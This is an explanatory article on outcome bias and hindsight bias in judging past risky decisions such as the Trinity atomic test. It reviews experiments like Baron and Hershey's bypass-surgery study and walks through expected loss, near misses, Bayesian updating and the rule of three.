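# Outcome bias in judging past technological gambles

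## Decisions and their results: the basic terms

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the result adds no relevant information about what the decision-maker knew. People rate a surgeon's decision to operate lower if the patient dies than if a similar patient with the same odds recovers. Psychologists have studied the bias mainly with short stories of this kind. It also affects how people judge past technologies that could have gone badly wrong but did not.

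In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, put the chance very low, but nobody could rule it out because the reactions involved had not yet been measured. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion at the Trinity site in New Mexico, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

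The Trinity test showed that a bomb of that size does not ignite the atmosphere. It showed much less about the decision to go ahead, because the people at the site had to act on Bethe's estimate and whatever doubts remained about it. An observer who thought them reckless on 15 July 1945, the day before the test, had learned a fact of physics by 17 July but hardly anything new about the care they had taken.

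An ex ante judgment of a choice considers only what people knew before the result, while an ex post judgment also considers the result. Decision quality is judged ex ante, by how good a choice was given the information, options and stakes at the time. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet whose merit depends on the stakes and the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote him in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the best-known test of the bias. They also cite the French theologian Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people censure those who acted as wisely as they could but were unlucky.

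### Good and bad choices, good and bad results

Because chance affects results, good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones well. The Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser teaches this as a maxim, and his colleague Kelman (2022) illustrates it in *Good decision, bad outcome*. If the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is a good decision, even if the day stays dry and the umbrella proves a nuisance. Kelman makes an exception for people who do not mind getting wet. The exception matters because the quality of a decision depends on what the person values as well as on the odds.

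| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | A commuter carries an umbrella on a 95% forecast of rain, and it rains. | A couple buy a flat that makes sense on all they know; a pandemic follows and prices collapse. |
| **Bad decision** | A man drives home very drunk and has no accident. | A driver goes without car insurance and crashes in the tenth month. |

The flat was Zeckhauser's own. The uninsured driver comes from *Decision Chain*, a teaching page by the Decision Education Foundation, but in that version the driver gets through the year without a crash.

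The trouble comes from the two cells where the quality of the decision doesn't match the quality of the result. When a good decision ends badly, Kelman points out, people blame themselves or others for bad luck and waste time working out what went wrong when nothing did. Some grow so afraid of regret that they stop changing anything. Farnam Street's article *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Decisions* calls the opposite cell, a bad decision with a good result, the most dangerous, since the lucky chooser feels entitled to the success and carries on as before. Many near misses, events in which harm was avoided by chance, belong in that cell. For example, a child might run into the road two seconds after a drunk driver has passed, and the driver might wrongly remember the evening as proof of skill.

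Suppose instead that the child runs out two seconds earlier. Most people would blame that driver far more, although he drank as much and drove the same way. Philosophers call this moral luck, the apparent dependence of praise and blame on matters outside a person's control. Whether the extra blame is ever right is a moral question that decision quality does not settle. Baron and Hershey separated blame from decision quality in their experiments by asking people to rate the quality of thinking behind a choice. They avoided the word "responsibility" because there can be sensible reasons to punish an act more heavily when its consequences are worse.

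### Expected loss and acceptable risk

Grading a bet requires a way to combine the odds and the stakes. The simplest is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson traces the use of "risk" to mean this product to an influential 1975 American study of reactor safety. That meaning is now the standard technical one in many fields.

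An action that is certain to save 100 lives but has a 1 in 20 chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected loss of 10,000 × 1/20, or 500 lives. After subtracting the 100 lives saved, that is a net loss of 400 lives on average, which makes the action a terrible bet. Yet 19 times in 20 the disaster does not happen, and whoever gave the order looks brilliant because 100 people were saved and nobody died.

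The action would break even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, because the expected loss (10,000 × 1/100) would equal the 100 lives it saves. At 1 in 200 the expected loss falls to 50 lives, which makes the action a good bet on this measure. It will still kill 10,000 people one time in 200, and whoever chose it will then face a hard inquiry. A judge who looks only at results will therefore praise the 1 in 20 gamble almost every time and condemn the 1 in 200 gamble whenever it fails.

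Hansson gives a smaller case in which engineers must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% risk of collapse. They leave the bridge as it is, and the transport gets across. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual consequences, and on that view the engineers decided rightly. Hansson observes that this judgment goes against common moral intuitions.

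Expected loss is still a crude measure. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die has an expected loss of 0.0005. The second risk therefore ranks as better, even for someone who would give extra weight to avoiding a large disaster. Expected loss also ignores fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death has an expected loss of 0.9, and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each has an expected loss of 1, so concentrating the danger on one person ranks as better than spreading it.

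For that reason, whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than the average gain. An acceptable risk is a chance of harm that was justified ex ante by the benefits, the alternatives and the position of those exposed. The alternatives alone can change the verdict. If a slower method would save 90 lives with no chance of disaster, the 1 in 200 gamble, with its average gain of 50, no longer looks like a good bet. The position of those exposed includes whether they agreed to the danger and whether they share in the gain. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call decisions about acceptable risk an essential step in managing the hazards of technology.

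A risk threshold can make such a decision binding. It is a probability of harm, set in advance, above which the action will not go ahead. In the example, an agency that wanted a wide margin might set its threshold at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times stricter than the break-even point. Setting the threshold early matters because people who already want to save the 100 lives, or have already saved them, will find a risk of 1 in 20 easier to accept.

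### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the belief, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. People often confuse it with outcome bias because both begin when they learn the result. Hindsight bias distorts their memory of how probable the result was, while outcome bias distorts their judgment of the decision. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a story had ended rated that ending as more probable than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

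Baron and Hershey describe two ways a result can affect how people judge a decision. In the first, the result changes the judge's estimate of the odds. A judge who hears that a patient died concludes that death was always likely and rates the surgeon lower for ignoring the danger. In the second, the judge rates the surgeon lower because the patient died, whatever the odds. To isolate this direct effect, Baron and Hershey told people the odds, for example that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, and varied only the outcome. Ratings still depended on the outcome, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) found the same when it repeated the experiment with 692 participants.

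In ordinary life, hindsight bias and outcome bias can act at once, and the errors add up. In the earlier gamble, with its 1 in 20 chance of disaster, a judge who knew the true odds but not the result might give the decision 3 out of 10 (the scores are only illustrative). After the gamble succeeds, the judge begins to feel that the chance of disaster was more like 1 in 100. At those odds the expected loss equals the gain, so hindsight bias raises the score to 5. The judge then thinks of the 100 people who are alive, and outcome bias adds 2 points that no estimate of the odds could explain, for a final score of 7.

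If the 10,000 people had died, the same judge might remember the danger as 1 in 5, calculate an expected loss of 2,000 lives, and cut the score from 3 to 1. The judge would then take off the last point because of the deaths themselves. The choice and the true odds are the same in both cases, but the score is 0 if the people die and 7 if they don't.

A contemporaneous risk estimate, meaning a chance of harm recorded before the result was known, guards against only one of these errors. If the recorded estimate was 1 in 20, the judge can no longer shift it to 1 in 100 or 1 in 5, but can still add the 2 extra points because of the result.

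A decision's result can be fair evidence of how well it was made if the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks. If a space shuttle is lost and the public knows nothing of what the managers knew, it is reasonable to suspect a badly made decision, because the accident is evidence of what they knew. Baron and Hershey distinguish this private information from information that the decision-maker and the judge share. When the judge already has everything the decision-maker had, the result adds no evidence about the decision, and judging the decision by it is outcome bias. An experimenter can arrange this by giving judges all the facts in writing. For a historical decision, someone has to reconstruct the facts from memoranda and memories, so there is usually room to argue over whether a judge is being biased or drawing a fair inference.

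### Why technology is a hard case

Poker players call judging a play by whether it won the hand "resulting", which is a term of criticism according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for people who run organisations. The right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%, and a player who sticks to such plays will lose many hands but come out ahead over a long career. A long career makes those losses easier to accept. It also tests the player's judgment, since a player who has the odds wrong will eventually run out of money.

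A new technology seldom offers many trials to learn from. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a familiar component, which engineers know from long and well-documented use, with experts' estimates for a new type of component. Before the Trinity test, nobody had any record of nuclear explosions to consult, so confidence had to rest on a safety argument, the theory, models and calculations from which people conclude that an action is safe. An argument failure is a mistake in that reasoning. For example, a calculation may put the chance of an accident at one in a billion but contain an error, which is distinct from the unlikely accident that the calculation allows for. A single test without an accident does not show whether the argument was sound or reached the right answer by luck.

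Large stakes make the historical record harder to interpret. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi tried to relieve the tension before the Trinity test by offering a bet on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody could have collected on a bet that it would, and historians are in a similar position. Every account of Trinity comes from a world in which the atmosphere did not burn, and that would be true whether the chance had been one in a billion or one in two. This is an observer selection effect, a distortion that arises because only those who survive a risk can look back on it.

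Nobody asked the towns near the Trinity test site whether they accepted the risk, because the Manhattan Project was secret. Historians at the U.S. Department of Energy describe the test as the project's greatest single safety hazard, and the nearest people outside the test range were only twenty miles from the site. In a memorandum written before the test and since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, project scientists J. O. Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation.

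Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes individual risks from societal ones. Individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, are largely a matter of choice, while societal risks, such as those of a liquefied gas plant, tend to fall on people who did not choose them. Releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can likewise affect people who never use it.

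Requiring everyone's consent would not work as a remedy because, as Hansson notes, it would give each resident of a town a veto over anyone else driving there. He suggests looking for a fair exchange of risks instead. For example, two drivers each accept the danger from the other's car, and both gain. The families near Trinity may have gained from the end of the war, but nobody had asked whether they would accept the risk in return.

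The people who judge a gamble also change. Those who bore the risk die, and their descendants inherit the benefit without having faced the danger. Someone born after smallpox was eradicated has good reason to be glad that doctors took risks to fight it, but that gladness is not evidence of how large the risks were. In the worked example, the 100 people saved, and eventually their grandchildren, would be alive to write the history 19 times in 20. So would the other 10,000, most of them unaware that anyone had put them at risk.

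## What experiments show about judging choices by results

### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died.

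Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after pilot tests so that the decision would look difficult. The students rated 15 medical cases, with matching stories spaced far apart. Decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions that ended badly. In nearly half of the matched pairs, the students gave both versions the same rating. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the method probably hid part of the bias.

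Afterwards Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to consider results. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story told them. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey had 40 people judge bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated the gamble 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the wheel would have left him with nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

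People might also have taken a death as a sign of clumsy surgery. In a further experiment with 29 people, the physician only chose the operation, and hospital staff whom the physician had not selected carried it out. Baron and Hershey counted only ratings from people who said that results should not matter. The gap shrank to 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. People also predicted that a physician whose patient had done well would be more competent in future.

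In the last of the five experiments, 111 students from a decision-making class that Baron taught had a good reason to prefer the unlucky decision-maker. They imagined another student drawing cards for them both, with each to receive $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown mix. If every mix is equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of red on the next draw from it to about two in three, and drawing a black card lowers it to about one in three. The student drawing should stay with the mystery deck after a win and switch after a loss.

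In both versions the imagined student switched, so the student who lost had made the better choice. Of the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Larger samples

Twenty students are too few to show how large the bypass effect is. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the replication mentioned earlier, used 692 online participants who each read only one version of the story, so nobody could repeat a remembered rating. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

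The gap was larger than in 1988. Psychologists often express such a gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and conventionally call 0.8 large. Here d was 1.10 when the physician chose the operation and 0.77 when the patient did. Part of the increase may come from a quiz that participants had to pass before giving their ratings. One question asked whether the operation had succeeded, which may have led them to think the outcome mattered.

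These participants also disagreed with the Pennsylvania students about whether they should take the outcome into account. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that they should not, and they still rated success higher, with a d of 0.64, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.21 and 1.08. The paper's discussion section contradicts its results section by describing these 44 as people who thought results were important.

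So outcome bias sometimes violates a person's own standard and sometimes follows from a standard the person openly holds. A reminder to ignore the result might help the 44, but most of the others would first need persuading that they should ignore it.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave 2,058 Americans a version of the story that changed the odds as well as the result, as part of a long survey. Participants who read that the operation succeeded also read that 8% of patients die from it, while those who read that the man died saw a death rate of 2%. Anyone judging by the odds would therefore rate the decision higher in the version where he died. Participants instead rated it higher after the success (1.66) than after the death (0.88). The gap was similar when the same people rated the same version again about four weeks later.

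| Bypass story | Rating after success | Rating after death |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician chooses | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient chooses | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, physician chooses | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, patient chooses | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician chooses | 1.66 (death rate 8%) | 0.88 (death rate 2%) |
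| Toubia and colleagues, four weeks later | 1.64 (death rate 8%) | 1.04 (death rate 2%) |

The survey was conducted to build "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. The twins approved of the physician's decision, and their approval did not differ significantly with the outcome. Toubia and colleagues raise the possibility that the twins simply trust doctors more than people do, so this finding may not mean that they judged more carefully.

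### Money and visible effort

People who rate a story have no money at stake, so they may answer carelessly. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, used a game with real payments. One player won $6 if a die landed on a winning number, and began with one winning number out of six. A helper could buy the player up to four more, at 50 cents each. The player saw how many the helper had bought, so the roll of the die added no information about the helper's effort. The player could then pay to reduce the helper's earnings by up to $4, at 25 cents per dollar.

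Players who saw the roll before deciding took about $1.50 from the helper on average after a loss and about $0.50 after a win. Other players had to decide before seeing the roll, and their punishments tracked the helper's effort twice as closely. The difference matters because helpers who had held back bought more numbers after a punishment, while those who had already bought all four bought fewer.

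A player who has just lost $6 may punish out of anger or to even up the earnings. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited third parties who had no stake in the roll and had to spend their own money to punish. These third parties were just as biased as the players.

Brownback and Kuhn also let players protect themselves from outcome bias by not looking at the roll. When looking was free, nearly 90% looked, and 30% were willing to pay to look. The helpers understood the bias better. When they controlled whether the player saw the roll, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. Someone who controls the news about a result can therefore use outcome bias to their advantage.

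### Why results sway judgment

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overuse the rule of judging choices by their results. Results are fair evidence when a judge lacks some of the facts, but people keep relying on them even when they already know everything relevant. Some people may also doubt what the experimenter tells them about the odds.

Results may also change which arguments come to mind. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which was just as good an argument before the operation. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 people to rate the arguments for and against each decision as well as the decision itself. When a physician chose surgery, people gave more weight to the arguments in its favour if the patient survived. This shift did not appear when patients chose for themselves, but ratings of their decisions still depended on the result,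 so attention explains only part of the bias.

In the replication, when the physician made the choice, some participants objected on ethical grounds, mostly that the choice belonged to the patient. Sixteen people raised such objections when the operation succeeded and 29 when the patient died, although the patient's role in the decision was the same in both cases.

In one case from the 41-person experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 such women, 50 would have cancer and 40 of those would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 healthy women. A positive test therefore means a chance of 40 in 230, or about 17%, which is still too low for treatment. Since the X-ray cannot change the treatment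 decision, the physician should skip it.

On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated a physician who skipped the X-ray at -1.0 if the woman was healthy and -9.3 if she had cancer. They rated a physician who ordered it and got a negative result at 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. Both physicians got lower ratings when the woman had cancer, but in either case people rated the one who ordered the useless X-ray above the one who correctly calculated that it could be skipped.

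People may also treat luck as part of someone's character. One participant wrote that a good outcome shows that a physician "has good luck with his decisions". Brownback and Kuhn found something close to this belief in a game where third parties watched one round, guessed the helper's average effort over the whole game, and earned an extra $1 for a close answer. The third parties guessed lower for an unlucky helper than for a lucky one who had bought the same number of chances. Anger is unlikely to explain this gap, since a biased guess only cost the guesser money.

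### Judgments of right and wrong

Results affect moral ratings too. *No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, reports six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more when it happened to end badly. In an earlier version with two studies, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, participants also found the behaviour more blameworthy and wanted harsher punishment, apparently because they saw the act itself as less ethical.

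Judging an act less ethical because it turned out badly is harder to defend than wanting a harsher penalty for it, since an attempted murder is no more ethical when the victim survives. Many legal systems do set harsher penalties for worse results. In Oregon, as Brownback and Kuhn note, the minimum sentence was 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 for murder.

Independent evidence matters here because other researchers have challenged the data in some of Gino's papers. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint work came from, covers a related paper on harm and ethical judgment. Nobes et al. (2023) provide evidence from outside that group. Their participants assigned a character, Garmess, more blame and punishment when the other man in an otherwise identical story, Drake, turned out to be an innocent family friend. Nobes et al.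 also list many earlier studies with similar results, going back to 1966.

### Beyond invented cases

Most of this evidence comes from short invented cases with exact probabilities. Stating the odds allows a clean test, but real decisions rarely come with odds that everyone accepts. None of these experiments asked people to judge a historical technology. They show which way knowing about a success is likely to shift a judgment, but the shift can't be assumed to be the same size for a bomb or a vaccine as in the bypass story.

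The original experiment and its replication also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so they cannot show whether success raises ratings, death lowers them, or both. An experiment on investment decisions, which took ratings before and after the result, found that success can raise them. People who had strongly disliked a decision became satisfied with it once it paid off.

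Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied real decisions by coaches in the NBA, the main American professional basketball league. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one. Price explains in *The Blame Game*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, that such teams win nearly the same share of the five games before and after. Yet across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

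Coaches also reacted to luck. A free throw is an unopposed shot that a player takes after a foul, and the other team's coach can do almost nothing about whether it goes in. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was roughly half a percentage point more likely to change the starting line-up for the next game. BYU News, published by the university where the three economists work, reports that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season.

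A coach might instead be changing the line-up to reassure an impatient owner, in which case the owner is responsible for some of the bias. Either way, a chance result changes a real decision. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Do coaches stick with what barely worked?*, confirmed the NBA finding and found the same effect in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time in some cases.

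Scientists can also be swayed by results when they review each other's work. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers forged manuscripts that were identical, including their methods, except for their results. Reviewers recommended the version with a positive finding more often than the version with none. This is less clear evidence of outcome bias than the example of the coaches, because a journal may have its own reasons to prefer a positive finding.

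### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations tend to see a near miss as a sign that the system works rather than as a sign of danger. Managers count near misses as successes and feel safer, so they learn less from them than from obvious failures. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures but told only some of them about near misses. They distinguish between the risk calculated from statistics and the risk people feel, which a near miss can lower even when the calculated risk has not changed.

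Outcome bias in judging one decision can affect the next. In a 2012 abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin report that people who see near misses as disasters that did not occur then underestimate danger and make riskier choices, while those who see them as disasters that almost happened take more precautions.

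The same pattern appears when people judge a machine. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out which of two pictures they had seen before, with suggestions from an automated aid. After each of 40 rounds, participants rated how much they trusted the aid. Their trust fell more after a wrong suggestion when their final answer was also wrong than when they answered correctly anyway.

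Organisations can make near misses easier to recognise. In three studies, MBA students, NASA managers and NASA contractors examined near misses more critically after short messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or caution about risk.

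## How much a good result says about the risk that was taken

Baron and Hershey gave their participants every relevant fact about a decision, so they could call any effect of its result on the participants' judgments a bias. Outside the laboratory, people judging a decision rarely have all the relevant facts, and the result may be the best clue to the missing ones.

### What a judge can learn from a result

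Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision into three kinds. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knows at the time of the choice. Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating it, and Joint Information is what both know. The result is Judge Information, but it can help the judge guess at Actor Information, such as the odds a surgeon faced.

Baron and Hershey also accept that people can use results to learn the odds for next time, as with the mystery deck in their card experiment. This kind of learning helps only in a series of similar decisions.

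In the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer approached a car because the passenger fitted the description of a robber. The driver reached into his coat and the officer shot him dead, but a search found no weapon. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if going for a gun, and other witnesses disputed that. In 1988 a majority of the federal appeals court held that it was irrelevant that the driver was unarmed, because the jury must not have more information than the officer had. The dissenting judges thought this fact would help jurors decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

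Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts should consider such evidence more often than they do. The majority wanted to put the jury in the officer's position, but the jurors had not seen the movement and had to rely on conflicting accounts of it. An unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the empty coat was evidence of what the officer saw.

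Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, gives two conditions for this kind of reasoning: the decision-maker may have been in a position to know the danger, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. He illustrates the inference with two urns of 100 balls each, one with 75 red and 25 black, the other with 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to Group 1 and puts it back. Group 2 knows that Group 1 has seen a ball but doesn't know its colour, so it should think it 50% likely that the ball was red.

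The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone. Group 2 should now be 75% sure the urn is mostly red. The chance that Group 1's private ball was red is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If the mostly red urn stands for a dangerous product and the public red ball for an accident, the accident makes it somewhat more likely that the manufacturer had seen a warning sign.

In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) wrote that a result can be a "valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" whenever the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge (quoted in Sanchirico). The words "ought to have" matter for technology because an accident is evidence that a test would have found the danger, even if the manufacturer never tested its product and so had no private knowledge of it.

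Sanchirico uses this reasoning to question a well-known experiment on hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should hire an operator to watch for debris under its new drawbridge in winter, since a blockage could flood property upstream. Fewer than a quarter of those deciding in advance put the chance of a flood above 10%, compared with well over half of those acting as jurors after a flood. Sanchirico points out that the city had been running the bridge for months and plausibly knew more than the jurors about what might get stuck under it, so part of the gap could be sound inference from the flood.

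He has a similar doubt about Baron and Hershey's medical stories, because a physician may know things about a patient that an average death rate leaves out. He makes no such objection to their roulette bets, which also showed the bias.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a result can be informative even to a judge who has all the decision-maker's evidence, because people are often unsure what their evidence supports. In one of his examples, someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right, although the data have not changed.

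Hedden allows that people may shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them to protect their self-esteem. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists often know about these legitimate uses of results and design their studies around them, so there is still ample evidence for both biases. Hedden's argument is also about estimates of probability, so it does not explain why people who have read that 8% of patients die should think less of a decision because one patient died.

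Someone whose forecast fails can always answer that it was reasonable on the evidence available. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, accepts that this may be true but argues that the failure is usually some evidence against it. Forecasts that the evidence supports come true more often than those it doesn't, so a failure makes it more likely that the forecast was unsupported.

### Rewarding results when effort is hidden

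Judging people by results also has a practical use, because it can influence how they behave in future. An insurer that cannot watch its customers drive makes them pay part of the cost of an accident, since full cover might make them careless. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may likewise link their pay to what they achieve.

In 1979 the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately worked out how far pay should depend on outcomes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), their informativeness principle is that the best contract ties pay to every outcome that carries information about what the person did. It also filters out luck, so a manager's pay should depend on how the firm's shares do relative to those of similar firms, because the manager isn't responsible for a rise across the whole industry. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and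 the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often ignore this, for example when rising oil prices benefit nearly every oil company.

A related finding is that pay should depend less on performance when chance makes it harder to infer effort from the results. Chance almost entirely determines whether a rare disaster happens in a given year. Suppose a plant manager skimps on maintenance and so raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A bonus for each year without an explosion would go to the careless manager in 99.9% of years and to a careful one in 99.99%, so the owner would learn far more from the maintenance log.

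Such a bonus could even do harm if the owner also rewarded output. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for easily measured work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect creativity. Maintenance that prevents rare accidents is easy to neglect in the same way.

This does not excuse the players in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, who saw exactly how much their helpers had done and still punished them for bad luck. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, treats results as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true odds.

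### One success and one failure

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and counting cases shows how it works. Wittlin imagines 200 decisions, 100 good and 100 bad. Of the good ones, 75 turn out well, and of the bad ones, 75 turn out badly. That makes 100 bad results, 75 of them from bad decisions, so a judge who was 50% sure that a decision was bad should be 75% sure after a bad result and 25% sure after a good one.

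How much we can learn about a decision from its result depends on how common bad decisions are. If only 20 of the 200 decisions were bad, 15 of those would turn out badly, and so would 45 of the 180 good ones. Good decisions would then account for 45 of the 60 bad results, and a bad result would raise the chance that the decision was bad from 10% to 25%.

In *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply to Hershey and Baron, Lipshitz (1995) accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. A judge who jumped from 10% to 90% after one bad result would be making this kind of mistake, but one who moved to 25% would not.

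The same calculation is quicker with odds. The judge multiplies the starting odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In Wittlin's example, the odds that the decision was bad start at 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a bad result is 75% divided by 25%, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

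Suppose that a new machine is either dangerous, with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster each time it runs, or safe, with a chance of 1 in a million, and that the two are equally likely at the start. The machine runs once without harm. This outcome had a probability of 0.9 if the machine is dangerous and almost 1 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. The odds that the machine is dangerous fall from 1:1 to about 0.9:1, and the probability falls from 50% to about 47%.

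If the first run is a disaster instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.000001, which is 100,000. The machine is now 100,000 times more likely to be the dangerous kind than the safe kind.

Each further success multiplies the odds that the machine is dangerous by 0.9. It takes about 22 successes in a row to cut those odds tenfold, and even then there is a 9% chance that the machine is dangerous. If the next run then ended in disaster, the dangerous kind would be nearly 10,000 times more likely than the safe kind. It would take about 110 successes to outweigh a single disaster.

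The table repeats the calculation for different levels of danger. In each row the alternative is a risk of 1 in a million, and the two risk levels are assumed to be equally likely at the start.

| Risk if the machine is dangerous | Chance that it is dangerous after one success | Successes needed to shift the odds tenfold | Shift in the odds after one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 4 | 500,000 times |
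| 1 in 10 | 47% | 22 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 100 | 49.7% | about 230 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.97% | about 2,300 | 1,000 times |

A success is strong evidence only against the view that failure was likely. The Trinity test in July 1945 proved wrong anyone who was sure the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100 also expected the test to pass safely, so its success was hardly a reason to think that estimate too high. Observer selection effects weaken the evidence further when a failure would leave nobody to record it.

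When disasters are rare, a bad result is stronger evidence about the risk than a good one. In Wittlin's example, where three quarters of bad decisions end badly, a good result and a bad one shift the judge's belief by the same amount. When failure is usual, a good result is the stronger evidence, so a single recovery from a disease that has always been fatal strongly supports the treatment.

### The rule of three

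The machine example allows only two possible risks, but in practice the risk could take any value. The rule of three estimates how high it could still be after a run without accidents. If *n* trials cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/*n*, or about 3% after a hundred trials.

If the risk on each trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, if the risk is 3% per trial, the chance of getting through a hundred trials without harm is slightly less than 5%.

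The 95% means that if the risk were above the bound, a run this long without harm would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the risk lies below the bound, which would also depend on what was likely before the trials began.

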